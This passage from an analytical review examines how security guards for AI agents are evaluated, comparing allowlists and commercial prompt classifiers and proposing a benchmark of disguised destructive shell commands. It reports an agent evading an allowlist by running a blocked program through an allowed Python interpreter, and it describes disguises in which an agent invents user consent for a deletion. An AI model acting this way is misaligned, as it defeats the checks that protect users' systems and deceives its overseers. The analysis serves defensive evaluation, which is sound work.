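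Allowlists did less well in tests that used a similar story. Turning the allowlist on reduced the rate of attack effects from 98.1% to 50.0%. In one run, Qwen Code's allowlist blocked an unapproved checking program, but the agent then ran the same program through a Python interpreter that the list allowed. Zhu and colleagues used only two tasks for each type of list and reported no separate score for disguised commands, so their results are useful illustrations but a poor basis for ranking guards.

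Unequal preparation is a more serious objection to defaults. Chang and colleagues ran their rivals' guards at default settings but gave their own, GuardrailAgent, a preparation phase in which it collected about 2,400 jailbreak prompts. Some of these came from the same public collection as the test's two role-play templates, and GuardrailAgent caught every test prompt based on those templates. It also raised false alarms on 1.6% of harmless prompts, compared with 0.1% for Llama Guard 4. A stricter setting might have let Llama Guard 4 catch more attacks while still raising fewer false alarms than GuardrailAgent, but the published comparison can't show whether it would.

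Comparing guards at their default settings doesn't prevent selective tuning if a guard's author can choose the defaults after seeing the test. Parallax exempts seven kinds of action from its classifier, which raised too many false alarms on them. If Fokou drew up that list after seeing errors on the 50 harmless actions, the default's score of 0 false alarms out of 50 reflects tuning on those actions.

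Some guards have no usable default settings. Li had to write policy profiles and Yang had to write a prompt for NeMo Guardrails, so the testers' choices affected the scores.

Where guards have default settings, they can be compared at those settings. If one has both a lower miss rate and a lower false-alarm rate than another, it is better on that benchmark at those settings, however a user weighs the two errors. If each guard is better on one rate, one vendor may just have chosen a more cautious setting.

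### A vendor's comparison with three rivals

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails*, compared DKnownAI Guard, their company's product, with guards from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and the security company Lakera. They drew 1,018 texts at random from eight public datasets of malicious or harmful prompts. Reviewers checked every text and labelled 852 "block" and 166 "allow".

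| Guard | Missed (of 852) | False alarms (of 166) | What counted as a block |
|---|---|---|---|
| DKnownAI Guard | 30 (3.5%) | 16 (9.6%) | Any of three warning statuses |
| Lakera Guard | 40 (4.7%) | 21 (12.7%) | High-confidence detections only |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 109 (12.8%) | 17 (10.2%) | Any filter that responded |
| Azure Content Safety | 137 (16.1%) | 24 (14.5%) | A detected attack, or any harm rating above zero |

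DKnownAI Guard missed the fewest texts and raised the fewest false alarms, so it ranks first however a buyer weighs the two errors. But it raised only one fewer false alarm than AWS and missed only ten fewer texts than Lakera. The published totals aren't enough to tell whether chance could explain the gap with Lakera, because they don't show how many texts each guard caught that the other missed.

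Li and colleagues don't say whether they ran the products at their default settings or how they configured the filters, but they did set different standards for what counted as a block. They counted only confident detections from Lakera's guard, but any harm rating above zero from Azure. If they had also counted Lakera's less confident detections, it would have missed the same number of texts or fewer, perhaps fewer than DKnownAI Guard, but would probably have raised more false alarms. Azure's harm ratings already had the lowest possible cut-off, so a cut-off set too high for those ratings can't explain its misses.

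The labels come from the company too. Li and colleagues don't report how many people reviewed each text or how often they agreed. All 166 harmless texts come from collections of attacks, which makes them unusually ambiguous, so the false-alarm rates don't indicate how often the guards would interrupt ordinary work. Li and colleagues first attribute the false alarms to this ambiguity rather than to a deficiency in the guards, but in their conclusions they say Azure's false alarms reflect "a common deficiency in current security guardrails".

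The main limitation for command guards is the data. The eight datasets contain jailbreaks, prompt injections and toxic questions, but none is a collection of shell commands. The guards also judged prompts instead of actions an agent was about to take. Li and colleagues list "tool abuse" among the threats but give no separate score for it. In the formula, disguised destructive commands have a share of zero or nearly zero, so any of the four guards could be excellent or useless at recognising them without a visible change in its score.

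### A comparison that would test disguised commands

A better study would begin with a set of destructive commands and a set of harmless ones. The testers would write a disguised version of every command, which gives four groups. The table uses invented figures for three guards to show why the testers need all four groups.

| What the guard does | Plain destructive commands missed | Disguised destructive commands missed | Plain harmless commands stopped | Disguised harmless commands stopped |
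|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works out the effect | 5% | 7% | 2% | 4% |
| Blocks anything unusual | 5% | 3% | 2% | 85% |
| Takes the disguise at face value | 5% | 60% | 2% | 3% |

The three guards perform identically on plain commands. Adding disguised destructive commands reveals the third guard's weakness but makes the second look best. Only the disguised harmless commands reliably distinguish the second guard from the first.

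The testers would then compare verdicts within each pair, as in ToolRosetta. Suppose a guard catches *b* of *n* destructive commands only in plain form and *c* only in disguise. The disguise then raises the miss rate by (*b* − *c*) ÷ *n*. The testers should publish both counts, because the difference can be small even when many verdicts change. They should also include placebo edits like ToolRosetta's to measure the noise.

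The testers can check most labels by running the plain and disguised versions of each command in identical containers. They would keep a pair only if both versions change the same files in the same way, much as ParseGap scores effects instead of text. This also removes any disguise that accidentally breaks the command.

Jailbreak-style disguises keep the command the same and change the words around it. The harmless counterpart is a case in which those words are true. For example, an agent might claim that the user has agreed to a deletion. In the harmless version, the user did agree earlier in the conversation, and in the disguised version, the agent made it up. Running the command can't show whether the user gave permission, so at least two people should label these cases independently and report how often they agree.

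Each kind of disguise needs its own score, because a guard may handle encoded text well but fail when an agent spreads the effect over several steps. Even if a guard catches all 50 test commands of one kind, the 3/*n* rule shows only that its miss rate is below about 6%. Catching all of 300 lowers that limit to 1%, but the commands should differ in more than their file names.

The commands should go straight to the guard. In Fokou's preliminary tests, three models acting as the agent refused to propose any of the attacks, so no attack succeeded whether the guard was on or off. When Fokou then sent the attacks directly to the guard, the results differed between settings.

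The testers should record the version of every guard and freeze its rules, prompts and thresholds before anyone sees the test commands. As with AgentTrust, an outsider should write the disguises, and the testers should publish the first set of verdicts even if a vendor fixes the errors a day later. A vendor can change a guard without notice if it runs on the vendor's own servers, so the report should also give the test dates.

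Testers can address the dispute over defaults by scoring each guard twice. First they run every guard as shipped. Then they give each vendor the same practice examples and the same amount of time to adjust its guard, and they score the adjusted guard once on the unseen commands. If the testers built one of the guards, it gets no more time than the others. The first score is for people who install a guard without changing its settings, and the second is for those willing to configure it.

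For guards that produce a numerical score, the testers should also vary the threshold. They could set every guard to raise false alarms on, say, 1% of ordinary harmless commands and then compare how many disguised commands each one misses. If one guard misses fewer at every false-alarm rate, the choice of threshold doesn't affect which guard ranks first. If the order changes with the rate, a user who can tolerate only a few interruptions may need a different guard than a user protecting a production database. Guards that return only verdicts offer fewer settings to compare. The testers can still count "ask" first as stopping the command and then as allowing it, and try any stricter mode the vendor provides.

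Such a study is a manageable size. Testing 300 destructive and 300 harmless commands, each in two versions, requires 1,200 verdicts per guard for one kind of disguise at one setting, slightly more than the 1,018 texts that Li and colleagues sent to each product. Running the guards would probably be cheap, judging by what ToolRosetta's main test cost. Most of the expense would be paying people who can write convincing disguises and check that the disguised commands still do what the originals did.
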